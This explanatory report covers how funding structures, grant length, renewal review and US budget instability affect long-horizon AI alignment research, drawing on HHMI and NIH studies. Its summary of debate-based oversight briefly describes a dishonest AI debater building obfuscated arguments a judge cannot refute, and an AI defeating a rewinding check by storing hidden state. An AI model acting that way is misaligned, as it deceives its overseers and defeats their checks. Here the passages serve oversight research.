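# Funding structures for long-horizon alignment research through political cycles

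## What does long-horizon alignment research need from its funders?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and remain under human oversight. Universities, charities, government institutes and AI companies all do it, and its funding has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (a category somewhat wider than alignment) at $351 million for 2025 in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and expected more than $1 billion for 2026.

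Some of this work produces results within months. Before a company releases a model, testers can spend a few weeks trying to make it help with a cyberattack or deceive its users, and then write up what they found. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. A funder of such testing knows by the next budget whether it found anything.

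Long-horizon research takes longer than an ordinary grant cycle, about three years, to show whether it has succeeded or failed. Work on a mathematical theory of learning is an example. A neural network can do well on everything it was trained to do and still act unsafely in a setting its training never covered. The AI Security Institute's *Learning Theory* describes researchers' hope of turning the factors behind such failures into means of control. Nobody knows how long that will take, or whether a usable theory exists.

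### Eight years of proofs about debate

Proofs that an oversight method is sound give a better sense of the timescale, because their record is longer. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge. They proved that, in an idealised version where the debaters have unlimited computing power and one argues for the truth, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

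Researchers have been removing those assumptions ever since, as Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*. Work published in 2024 replaced the unlimited debaters with efficient ones. In 2026 Chen, Kalai and Xi removed the need for a truthful debater, but this required much more work from the judge. Guan and colleagues then reduced that work by letting the judge rewind a single AI system to a saved state and ask it a different question, so that the system cannot tailor one answer to fit another.

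Their theorem covers computations that rely on many small look-ups, such as human judgements or database queries, and whose output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the look-ups are wrong. If the AI's final answer is false, more than that fraction of its claimed look-ups must also be false, so a random check of roughly 1/ε of them will probably expose one. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information where the rewind does not reach. In a trial with a handwritten-digit classifier, the judge made a median of about 76 look-ups, whereas running the largest computation directly would have taken about 67 million. This is a real advance, but the theorem applies only to a restricted class of problems and has been tested only in a toy experiment.

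One old flaw has remained unsolved through several of these results. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, ran debates between people who argued over physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She quickly fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but her 2020 findings included one she could not fix. A dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that neither side could locate the error, leaving the judge no good reason to reject it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a way round the problem, subject to a further "stability requirement", but Irving told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the field still has no good solution. A funder who asked for a verdict in 2023 would have found a well-understood flaw with no good fix, and could not have told whether one was near.

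Theoretical work may not always be this slow. Computers can check proofs, and AI systems have begun to settle open mathematical problems, so some theorists expect to move much faster. Failure can also become clear early. The new executive director of the Alignment Research Center, a theory group, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, and writes in *Returning to ARC* that if it fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. A funder who committed for ten years without reviewing the work could keep paying for an approach that the researchers themselves had abandoned.

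### What one agenda costs

Irving now leads research at Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by members of the AI Security Institute's alignment team and of Timaeus, which applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to neural networks. Resolution's researchers want guarantees that a training method will converge on a tolerably low chance of unsafe behaviour, given enough time and data. Mathematicians have convergence guarantees for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks. Resolution is therefore pursuing several lines of research at once, including learning theory and methods for supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, and its founders describe these as bets, "all of which could fail".

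Salaries are a large part of the cost. Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and competes with AI companies to hire them. Its advertisement for a *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000. Paying 60 people the second-lowest rate, $346,000, would cost about $21 million a year before benefits.

Theorists need less computing power than a company training a frontier model, but Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with proofs and on processors for small and medium experiments. It also expects to pay for security, since companies may refuse to share their strongest models with an outside group that cannot protect them.

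The need that is easiest to overlook is time with nothing to publish. Resolution's founders say that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and a researcher can spend a year on a definition and then discard it. The founders also count a well-understood obstacle as a useful result, but a funder who counts only working methods would record the same year as a loss.

Coefficient Giving agreed to pay for all this. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base sum and the other $52 million depends on how hiring goes and how much computing the staff need. Unusually, neither condition is a research result. The base alone would pay those sixty salaries for about five years, with nothing left for computing.

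### How the work gets lost

A gap between grants can end a line of research even when nobody decides to end it. The AI Security Institute's grant programme, the Alignment Project, received more than 800 applications in its first round and made 60 awards from a £27 million fund. The institute announced the awards in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and promised to open applications for another round in the summer. Its page *Our priority research areas* still included that promise in March 2026. By August, the institute stated on the programme's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A team whose six-month project finished that summer had no second round to enter, and researchers on short contracts seldom wait to see whether more funding comes.

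Renewal brings a different danger, because the researcher has to show results. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended four to six months for projects that the institute funded directly and 6 to 24 months for the rest. The institute pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports. If a team cannot finish, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, and if the lead researcher moves to another university, the agreement ends. The institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes training, long-term equipment and contingency funds. These terms suit people who already know what they will deliver, although the institute told applicants, credibly, that it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits. A researcher still looking for the right definition cannot honestly promise a milestone and will be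 tempted to propose a smaller project.

New leaders, or current ones who change their minds, can redirect money without cutting the total. The AI Security Institute is a directorate of a government department, so a new minister can change its priorities. Private donors can change course even faster. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn and others, announced its 2026 recommendations on September 30 and three days later withdrew the one for the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that the fund cited his public statements, not his research, as the reason.

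Steering by a funder with a stake in the results is harder to see. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also belong to the coalition. The programme's rules could allow pressure, since certain funders may score applications by additional methods of their own and restrictions on publication may depend on whose money is involved, though the companies' membership is not evidence that anyone has distorted the research. Companies could also exert influence through access to their models, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out the institute has no legal power to demand and gets only through goodwill. Resolution's founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they might need to "yell" if alignment proves hard, and partly because they think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to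 too few approaches, most of them experimental. They were recruiting for a rival institution when they wrote that, so their account of the companies deserves some caution.

### Who decides, for how long, and who can stop the money

An annual appropriation is public money that a legislature must approve each year. Lawmakers set the total, an agency usually chooses the recipients, and lawmakers can end the programme by approving no money for it. A multi-year settlement is a government spending plan that ministers agree among themselves for several years. Departments can plan around it, but a later government can revise it.

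Some governments let the staff of an arm's-length body, a publicly funded organisation that ministers do not run day to day, choose which projects to support. Ministers can still shrink its budget, and a legislature can abolish it. Any of these arrangements can also use upfront funding, where the funder sets aside the whole cost of a multi-year grant in the year of the award. A later cut then affects new applicants rather than researchers who already have grants.

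Funders can then get the money to researchers through project grants, investigator awards or block funding. A project grant pays for a specified piece of work over a fixed term, usually with set deliverables. Reviewers choose the project, and the funder can stop the grant if a milestone is missed or decline to renew it. An investigator award is long, flexible funding that a panel gives to a researcher without tying it to one project. If the funder stops it, this usually happens at a review at the end of the term. The German investor Jan Beckers has promised something similar, €50 million over three to seven years for people more than for set projects. Block funding is a lump sum to an institution, whose directors divide it among their own researchers until the funder reconsiders the whole grant. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution works much like this, because Resolution's research directors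 have wide freedom over what their teams do.

Private wealth can fund research through an endowment, which invests capital and spends the returns, usually preserving the principal. Trustees decide how to spend the money, potentially forever, and bad markets are a more likely threat to the funding than politicians. A spend-down fund also has trustees, but they plan to spend all its capital within a limited time.

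Large philanthropic grants come from a living donor or the donor's staff, who can decline to renew for any reason. These grants are often short despite their size. Coefficient Giving described more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three, so both recipients will be asking for money again within one ordinary grant cycle. Company money covers in-house salaries, gifts to outsiders and free computing. Managers decide how to spend it and can usually change their plans at the next budget unless a contract binds them. Nvidia's pledge of computing "valued at $250 million" to British research on the safety and security of AI agents runs for five years, which is long for this field.

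Researchers often rely on several of these funding sources at once. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* had one author supported by a Coefficient Giving grant and another by an institute of the US National Science Foundation, which depends on annual appropriations.

### Five tests

Length of commitment, the number of years for which a researcher can count on the money, is the easiest thing to measure. It may be shorter than the funder announced. Tolerance for failure concerns whether a researcher can still get funding after an honest attempt fails.

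Insulation is how well a funder's money, mission and decisions survive a change of government or political mood. All three matter, because a funder can keep its budget and still lose its mission. Accountability is outsiders' ability to learn how a funder spends its money, question it and make it correct mistakes. Exposure to capture is the risk that a funder's own interests will shape which questions researchers ask, which results are published or who gets hired.

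Insulation from politics can conflict with public accountability, as the Resolution grant shows. The money did not need a legislature's approval, and an election cannot take it back. Resolution had its answer six weeks after the first conversation. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This suits researchers who fear political interference, but it gives everyone else little means of holding the funder accountable. The grant had been public knowledge since July, and both sides have written about it, but on November 1, 2026 it was still missing from Coefficient Giving's public database, according to Manifund. A citizen who thought the grant was a mistake would have nobody to petition. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, answers to ministers, whom members of Parliament can question about its grants,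 but those ministers can also reorganise the institute whenever they like.

### Borrowed evidence

No controlled study compares funding structures, such as long awards and short grants, within alignment research. The Alignment Project comes close to offering a substitute. It shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, so an economist could one day compare the funded work with what became of the 41 or so proposals that missed out. But this would not show whether five-year awards work better than one-year awards, because it would only compare funded proposals with unfunded ones. Any difference might also reflect the quality of the proposals, since reviewers preferred the ones that were funded.

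Most of the causal evidence therefore comes from other sciences, chiefly biomedicine, where far more researchers have worked for far longer under different funding rules. Biomedical studies can show how scientists respond to longer contracts or sudden cuts, but the size of the effect could be quite different in alignment research. Alignment researchers often rely on companies with a stake in the findings for the systems they study, and many think powerful AI may arrive before a ten-year award runs out.

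## Does long-term funding of people produce riskier research?

Economists who favour long awards usually start by arguing that an untested method will probably disappoint, so people who lose their pay or position when it does will keep to methods they know. Gustavo Manso formalised this argument in *Motivating Innovation* (2011). In his model, a worker chooses in each of two periods between a conventional method with a known chance of success and a new method whose chance is unknown. The new method looks worse at first, but one success would show that it is probably better than the conventional method, and after a failure the worker can go back.

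Suppose a known method yields 1 in each period. A new method has a 25% chance of yielding 3 in every period and otherwise yields nothing. Over a single period the new method is worth 0.75 on average, so nobody would choose it. Over two periods, a researcher who tries it has a 25% chance of getting 6. If it fails, she gets nothing in the first period, then returns to the known method and gets 1 in the second. Trying the new method is therefore worth 0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1 = 2.25 on average, against 2 for using the known method throughout.

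If failure ends her funding, she can no longer go back to the known method, and the experiment is worth 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. She will choose the known method from the start, although nothing about the science has changed. The funder could give the second period's money to someone else who uses the known method and still collect 2.25 on average. The funder therefore loses nothing at that moment by cutting off a failed project, but the harm comes earlier, when researchers who expect to be cut off decide what to propose.

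The example also shows why a long award may encourage less risk than its length suggests. Let q be the chance that the new method works and T the number of periods. A researcher who can switch back after a failure should experiment if 3Tq + (T − 1)(1 − q) is more than T, so q must exceed 1/(2T + 1). That is 20% for two periods and about 9% for five. If a first failure ends the funding, she should experiment only if 3Tq is more than T, so q must exceed one third however large T is. By this arithmetic, a ten-year award that ends if the first year's work fails encourages no more risk than a one-year award.

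Manso's general version counts only successes and failures. If the known method succeeds with probability p, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to s, then the new method is worth trying when its initial estimated chance is at least p/(1 + s − p). For example, if the known method works half the time and a single success would raise the new method's estimated chance to 90%, the new method is worth trying even if its initial estimated chance is only 36%.

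Researchers can also take the money and do nothing, so Manso adds an employer who must design a contract for a worker who may explore, use conventional methods or shirk. The best contract for exploration tolerates early failure, or even rewards it, and pays well for later success. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The contract also needs a long commitment and prompt feedback. The threat of dismissal deters shirking but also pushes people towards conventional methods, so the theory does not generally support funding people for life without review.

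Manso and Florian Ederer tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* by having people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods. Participants could fine-tune the previous manager's product or try something different, such as moving the stand (*Incentives for Innovation*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008). They innovated more and performed better when their pay tolerated early failure and rewarded long-term success than when they received ordinary performance pay or a fixed wage. This suggests that security works best when combined with a reward for long-term success. But the participants saw their profits after every period, while a mathematician working on a theory of neural networks gets no such feedback.

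### The Howard Hughes comparison

The best-known evidence from working scientists concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American nonprofit that gives investigator awards to biomedical researchers at their own universities. In the 1990s these awards lasted five years, and HHMI usually renewed them at least once. The first review was lenient, and scientists who lost the award received two more years of funding while they looked for another source. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, relied on project grants with shorter cycles, set deliverables and stricter renewal.

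In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) followed 73 HHMI investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995. Because HHMI picks people who are already outstanding, the economists compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with ordinary NIH grantees. The prizewinners still had weaker records than the HHMI group, so the economists gave more weight to those who resembled HHMI appointees. To do this, they estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from characteristics such as gender, career age, type of laboratory, past NIH funding and number of high-impact papers published as head of a laboratory.

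Weighting cannot remove every difference, so the economists also measured how much each group's output changed after the HHMI appointments and subtracted the prizewinners' change from the investigators'. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any fixed advantage one group had. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the appointments.

The economists' preferred estimates are that the award increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more "flops", papers that drew fewer citations, adjusted for age, than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Compared with the prizewinners, they used newer keywords in their papers, changed their keywords more after the appointment, and drew citations from a wider range of journals.

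These results fit Manso's theory, though the increase in flops is weaker evidence of risk-taking than it seems. If a scientist publishes 39% more papers and 35% more flops, the share of papers that flop hardly changes. Hits, however, grew much faster than output. This could be because the award made scientists bolder, or because it went to people who were about to do their best work anyway.

José Luis Ricón, who examined the study on his blog Nintil, thinks selection may explain much of the effect. Before the award, the average HHMI investigator already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the average prizewinner. By the end of the study, the ratio was 2.65. The later ratio is based on career totals, which include papers from before the award, so it understates any effect the award had. The study's selection model explained only about 16% of the variation in who was appointed. HHMI also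 interviewed its candidates and could have noticed promise that their publication records didn't show.

He compares the prizewinners to fund managers with five good years behind them, some of whom were skilled and some lucky. The lucky ones will do worse afterward. The prizewinners' output of top papers did fall after the HHMI appointments, and the study does not explain why. If luck explains the fall, the method would overstate HHMI's effect, because the gap between the two groups opened partly through the prizewinners' decline.

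The size of the effect also depends on the method. The 96% figure comes from a version of difference-in-differences that the economists themselves say is more easily biased by trends already under way. Their plainer version gives 43%, as Ricón points out. The evidence for novelty is also weaker with the plainer method, under which the difference in keyword age is not statistically significant. In other estimates, the difference is about 0.027 years, or ten days.

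Azoulay and colleagues answered some of these objections. Universities nominated the candidates, who could not apply for themselves as they can now, so adventurous scientists were not simply volunteering. The two groups were also well matched beforehand on the novelty of their topics and the range of journals citing them. And if HHMI had merely picked more talented scientists, they should have produced proportionally fewer flops as their hits increased, but they did not. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and would have nominated creative people anyway. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out that expert judges had spotted scientists who were about to break new ground.

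The award probably did encourage some bolder work, but 96% is a poor basis for planning a budget. Even the 43% figure combines the effects of everything HHMI provides, and it comes from a small group of elite biologists. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015), a teaching case built around a fictional official, reports that HHMI appointed about 20 investigators a year when the NIH was funding some 2,000 new ones, and that many NIH staff doubted HHMI's careful reviewing could work on that scale.

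### Taking the package apart

An HHMI investigator gets more years of funding, more freedom, more money and the prestige of the HHMI name, usually on top of a secure university post. A funder who can afford only some of these needs to know which ones matter.

Grant length is the easiest feature to study on its own. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 research-active American professors to imagine receiving an unexpected grant. They randomly varied its size from $100,000 to $2 million and its length from two to ten years. The professors could spend the money on any research, so their freedom did not vary with the grant's length. Each then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from five options: riskier projects, faster work, less familiar topics, larger versions of current projects, or more accurate results.

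About 53% chose riskier projects, but grant length made no detectable difference to that choice on average. Doubling the length did reduce the share who chose faster work, by about 4 percentage points.

The average combines two groups that responded differently: professors with tenure, a permanent post that a university can rarely take away, and those without it. The effect of doubling a grant's length on willingness to take risks was about 7 percentage points larger for tenured professors. Since 59% of the sample had tenure and the average effect was near zero, this implies a modest rise among tenured professors and none among the rest. Myers and Tham draw the same conclusion, and suggest that untenured professors may face a career review too soon for a longer grant to matter. In Manso's model, this corresponds to the university still being able to end the experiment even if the funder will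 not.

Tenure wasn't randomly assigned, though, and tenured professors are also older, better known and have more funding from other sources, any of which might make them more willing to take risks with a long grant. The professors were also reporting only their intentions, and just 3.3% of those invited completed the survey, although those who did resembled the others in funding and publications. Lengthening or enlarging a grant by a realistic 15 to 30% changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

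Professors also put little value on longer grants. When asked to trade money for duration, they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year, on grants averaging almost $800,000. Those who could easily raise money elsewhere and those more comfortable with risk cared least about the extra time. An award that offers more years in exchange for less money may therefore appeal most to cautious applicants, which is a problem for anyone who hopes long awards will attract daring ones.

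Larger budgets also seem to do little for exploration. In the same survey, bigger grants led professors to expand their existing projects, and there were weaker signs that they moved away from new topics. The HHMI study could not isolate the effect of money because the economists lacked the laboratories' complete budgets. The investigators' NIH funding fell from 1.35 times the prizewinners' average before the award to 0.82 times by the end of the study. HHMI was therefore partly replacing government money, and the gap in total budgets may have been smaller than the award suggests.

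The NIH imitated HHMI with its Director's Pioneer Award, which selects people for ambitious ideas and funds them for up to five years, without renewal. An evaluation that Ricón summarises compared 35 Pioneers from 2004 to 2006 with HHMI investigators, finalists who narrowly missed the award and ordinary NIH grantees. It used citations and 94 experts' ratings of 1,923 papers. Pioneers did about as well overall as HHMI investigators, whose support typically lasted some 16 years, and better than the finalists and ordinary grantees. The experts rated the HHMI papers somewhat higher, but the gap was modest given how much longer HHMI's support lasted. Selection could again account for much of the Pioneers' lead, because the finalists had slightly weaker records beforehand.

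Spending the same money on randomly chosen NIH project grants would have produced about twice as many papers as the Pioneers did and, in most simulated portfolios, more total citations. The Pioneers' best papers drew more citations than the best papers from ordinary grants, but the evaluation has no estimate of what each of those papers cost. A funder might still prefer the Pioneers if it wanted one exceptional result more than a steady supply of useful papers.

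Freedom is harder to measure, partly because project grants often allow more of it than their terms suggest. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two and advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH funded him, and he spent nearly all his effort on the third. It worked within four years, and the reviewers who renewed his grant wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Capecchi said that if he had lacked strong data by the deadline, his NIH funding would have ended abruptly. He was free to explore but had no protection if he failed, and few people would take that risk.

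Applicants for the Pioneer Award had similar flexibility. About 80% of those turned down still did at least part of the research they had proposed, and 24% did all of it, using other grants or no grant. Among 21 Pioneers interviewed for an earlier evaluation, seven had changed their plans and six thought their project had failed. Researchers clearly use the freedom to change plans, but nobody has compared two groups with the same money and time that differed only in that freedom.

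The effect of prestige is even less certain. HHMI laboratories trained nearly five times as many future winners of early-career prizes as the prizewinners' laboratories did. Azoulay and colleagues thought adventurous students and postdoctoral researchers might be seeking out the HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the apparent effect of long funding comes from HHMI's prestige attracting recruits, and a new funder could not reproduce that part just by writing longer contracts.

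### What happens when the grant comes up for renewal

Manso's argument depends on what researchers expect to happen after a failure, so renewal decisions deserve as much attention as the length of the first award. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) studied 103,164 funding cycles of the NIH's standard project grant between 1980 and 2015, about 45% of which led to a renewal. Scientists disagree about what counts as risk, so they used four measures, all based on the papers each grant produced. They compared the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest, allowing for differences between investigators, institutions and review panels.

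| What made a grant risky | How much less often the riskiest tenth won renewal than the safest |
|---|---|
| A wide spread between its most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Papers that displaced earlier research instead of building on it | 11.1 points |
| A move away from the investigator's own earlier topics | 6.9 points |
| Topics unlike those of other scientists in the field | 4.0 points |

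Risky grants did worse on every measure. At the next review, a change of direction counted against a scientist about as heavily even when they had proposed it in the original application and the NIH had agreed to pay for it.

These are correlations, as Azoulay and Greenblatt stress. Their data do not distinguish scientists whom reviewers rejected from those who never applied again. Azoulay and Greenblatt also infer risk from results, so a grant may look risky because some of its work failed, and reviewers may be reacting to the failure rather than to the risk. This hardly matters for Manso's theory, since a scientist who expects reviewers to punish failure has the same reason to avoid risk. The comparison also leaves out risky proposals that never won a first grant, so the true penalty could be larger than the estimate.

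Some penalty may be justified, because public funders have to show taxpayers that they spend money sensibly and many risky projects fail for good reason. But there are signs that the NIH's penalty is excessive. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones generally produced papers that later patents cited more often, as one would expect if reviewers had held risky work to a higher standard. The result reversed for one measure, the spread in citations, after an adjustment for earlier productivity. On most measures, the penalty was heavier for new investigators. It appeared lighter for members of the National Academy of Sciences, but there were too few of them to estimate this precisely.

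Reviewers have shown similar caution in experiments. In *Peer review* (2022), reviewers scored mock assessments that varied in strengths and risks, and the risks predicted their scores more strongly than the strengths did. However, scientists do not always prefer the safe choice. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) found that scientists see some value in proposals that split the reviewers, and that the leading experts on a topic favor them most. This preference weakens when budgets are tight but does not disappear. A funder could therefore make its reviews more open to risky proposals by giving more weight to expert disagreement, without lengthening its grants.

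Novelty differs from risk, since a new question may almost certainly have an answer and an old problem may have defeated everyone who tried it. In the NIH data, grants whose papers combined topics in new ways won renewal more often, while risky grants won it less often by about the same amount. Studies that use novelty to measure risk can therefore make competitive funding look more favorable to risky research than it is.

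Professors in Japan can draw on both competitive project grants and block funding. In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) used a survey of Japanese research projects and data on the resulting papers to test the common complaint that competition makes research more conventional. On average, papers from competitive grants were more novel than papers from block funding.

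That advantage held only for senior and male researchers. Among junior researchers and women, competitive funding was associated with less novelty than block funding. Economists and sociologists who study peer review have long suspected that panels accept unorthodox ideas more readily from established researchers, and these results fit that suspicion. But the study is cross-sectional, and researchers may take different kinds of ideas to each funding source, so it cannot show that moving a junior researcher to block funding would change what they work on.

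Secure funding was associated with more novel research among junior researchers in Japan, while Myers and Tham found that longer grants made no difference for untenured professors in America. The results may differ because the two kinds of security do. Japanese researchers receive block funding without competing for it and regardless of past performance, so they don't have to persuade a panel that their ideas will work. An untenured American professor with a longer grant still faces the same judges when her university decides whether to keep her. Sparing early-career researchers an evaluation may therefore matter more than postponing one.

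### How far this applies to alignment

Many alignment researchers work at nonprofits or on short contracts, without tenure. The nearest comparison is the untenured professors in Myers and Tham's study, and the findings for them are not encouraging. Five years of project money may change little for a researcher whose own job lasts for two. A funder could pay for an employment contract as long as the grant, or copy HHMI's two years of support after a failed renewal. The second option gives researchers time to find other work without obliging the funder to continue a project that is no longer worthwhile. It would also reduce the disruption from funding gaps, which can break up a team.

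Tenured mathematicians and computer scientists who take up alignment are better placed to take risks. A longer grant might do more for them, and it need not cover their whole salary. But the American professors in the survey had, on average, about $430,000 of research money guaranteed for the next five years and expected to raise more. A theorist at a nonprofit with one large donor has far less to fall back on. She would probably give up more than $50,000 for another year of funding, since professors who found it hard to raise money elsewhere valued extra years more. Even so, a longer grant might not make her research bolder.

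Citations are a poor measure of success in alignment research. A heavily cited paper may describe a popular method that later fails on stronger systems, and discovering an obstacle, such as the flaw Barnes found in debate, may save other researchers years of work but attract few citations. Some of the most useful negative results could be flops by the HHMI study's definition, so the estimates of 43% and 96% have no obvious equivalent in alignment. Expert ratings like those used to evaluate the Pioneer Award would be more informative, but alignment is a small field, and many of the people qualified to judge a result know its author or depend on the same funder.

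The small pool of proven researchers is a harder problem. HHMI looked for scientists who had already run a laboratory, won NIH money and published a major paper without their mentor. Even the ordinary NIH grantees in Azoulay and Greenblatt's data averaged almost 19 years past their final degree. Debate, one of the older ideas in alignment, dates only from 2018. An alignment funder who required an HHMI-style record would soon run out of candidates. Relaxing the standard would mean making long commitments on much weaker evidence. HHMI never tried this, so the biomedical studies can't show how well it would work.

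Early reviews could help if a disappointing result does not automatically end the funding. In Manso's theory, prompt feedback matters as well as patience, and some alignment theorists expect to learn within a year whether their main approach is failing. A funder could then ask what the team has learned and let it switch to something else. The team would keep the option of going back, which made the experiment worthwhile in the two-period example.

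The time available also affects how much risk makes sense. The Alignment Research Center's director gives its most ambitious goals roughly a 10% chance of success. With the payoffs in the example, a 10% chance is worth taking if there are five periods in which to use a success, but not if there are only two, as there might be if powerful AI arrives soon. A larger payoff can make up for the shorter time. If success were worth ten times as much as the known method instead of three, a chance of just over 5% would be enough even with two periods.

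## What do unstable public budgets do to research?

In the United States, Congress votes most public research money one year at a time, and a grant that looks long is often a series of short ones that depend on each year's budget. Until 2025, the NIH usually approved a project for four or five years but paid for each year separately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026). It renewed most grants for their full term, but it had "no legal obligation" to pay for any year beyond the current one.

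### From request to grant

The US fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the year in which it ends. Well before then, agencies send their requests to the president, who reviews them and sends Congress a single budget request. This request influences Congress but does not bind it. House and Senate committees write separate spending bills, the two chambers settle their differences, and the president signs or vetoes the result (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025, *Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States*).

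If Congress hasn't passed a budget by October 1, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally funds programmes at the previous year's rate. If it passes neither, much of the government shuts down.

The NIH's 2026 budget went through all of these stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* (2026). President Trump sent Congress an outline in May 2025. A Senate committee approved its own bill 26 to 3 in July, and a House committee approved another 35 to 28 in September. Congress passed neither in time, so the government shut down from October 1 until November 12. A stopgap then provided funding until January 30. After a second lapse of a few days, the full-year budget became law on February 3, four months late.

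The president had asked for a cut of nearly 40% to the NIH's budget, but Congress gave it $47.2 billion, about 1% more than the year before, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). However, the government shutdown had almost stopped new grant funding. By the end of November 2025, the NIH had committed only about 5% as much grant money as it had by that date in each of the two previous years, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges' *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

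An administration can also hold back money after Congress has approved it. The Impoundment Control Act restricts this, and in August 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the NIH's parent department had broken that law by withholding NIH funds. A week earlier, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had abruptly paused NIH grant spending and then quickly restored it, as Axios (2025) reported. The NIH eventually spent its whole 2025 budget, but it committed $18.5 billion, more than half of its money for outside researchers, in the last three months of the year, according to the AAMC. Universities had to decide whom to employ without knowing until late in the year which of their grants would get money.

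Grants already under way are no safer. Between 2012 and January 2025, the NIH ended fewer than six grants midstream, according to a dissent by Supreme Court Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. By April 10, 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 1,392 terminated NIH grants with $539 million unspent. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* gives a much larger total of more than 3,800 grants and about $3 billion because it also includes National Science Foundation (NSF) grants and frozen grants. The NIH later restored many of the grants it had stopped.

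### Why new grants take the loss

An agency with an annual budget of 100 can run 100 four-year grants that each cost 1 a year, with 25 ending and 25 beginning every year. If Congress cuts the budget by 20%, the agency has 80 to spend, but it has already promised 75 to grants in their second, third and fourth years. It can start only 5 new grants instead of 25, an 80% fall.

The shortage also comes back. For the next three years, 25 old grants end each year and 25 new ones can replace them. Then the 5 grants from the lean year end, so only 5 new ones can be awarded, and that year's applicants face the same shortage even though the budget has not changed since. Managers could smooth this out by holding back some grants in the years when 25 end, if they knew the budget would stay level.

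Cuts above 25% reduce funding for work already under way. After a 40% cut, roughly what the president requested for the NIH, the imaginary agency would have 60 to cover the 75 it had promised to running grants. It could start nothing new and would have to cut those grants by a fifth.

With upfront funding, each four-year grant costs the agency 4 in the year of the award. A budget of 100 still starts 25 grants a year. A 20% cut lowers that to 20 and doesn't affect existing grants. Over four years, the agency starts 20 fewer grants under either system, but upfront funding spreads the loss evenly, with five fewer each year.

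Switching is the hard part because the agency must still pay 75 for its older grants in the first year. The remaining 25 covers only about 6 new ones at 4 each.

| Year | New grants with yearly payments and a lasting 20% cut | New grants with upfront funding in place and the same cut | New grants during a switch to upfront funding, with no cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 6 |
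| 2 | 25 | 20 | 12 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 18 |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

During the three years of the switch to upfront funding, the agency starts about half as many grants as usual. If it switched in the same year as a 20% budget cut, it could afford only one new grant. The best time to switch is therefore while the budget is growing, even though few people feel they need upfront funding then.

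In 2025, the NIH began a partial switch to upfront funding while its budget stayed level. The AAMC estimates that the share of competitive research project grants funded upfront rose from 10% in 2024 to 25% in 2025. The success rate for all competitive research project grant applications fell from 19% to 13%. The Congressional Research Service notes that applications also rose by 13%. Without that rise, the same number of awards would have given a success rate of nearly 15%, so extra competition accounts for less than a third of the fall. Upfront funding probably explains much of the rest.

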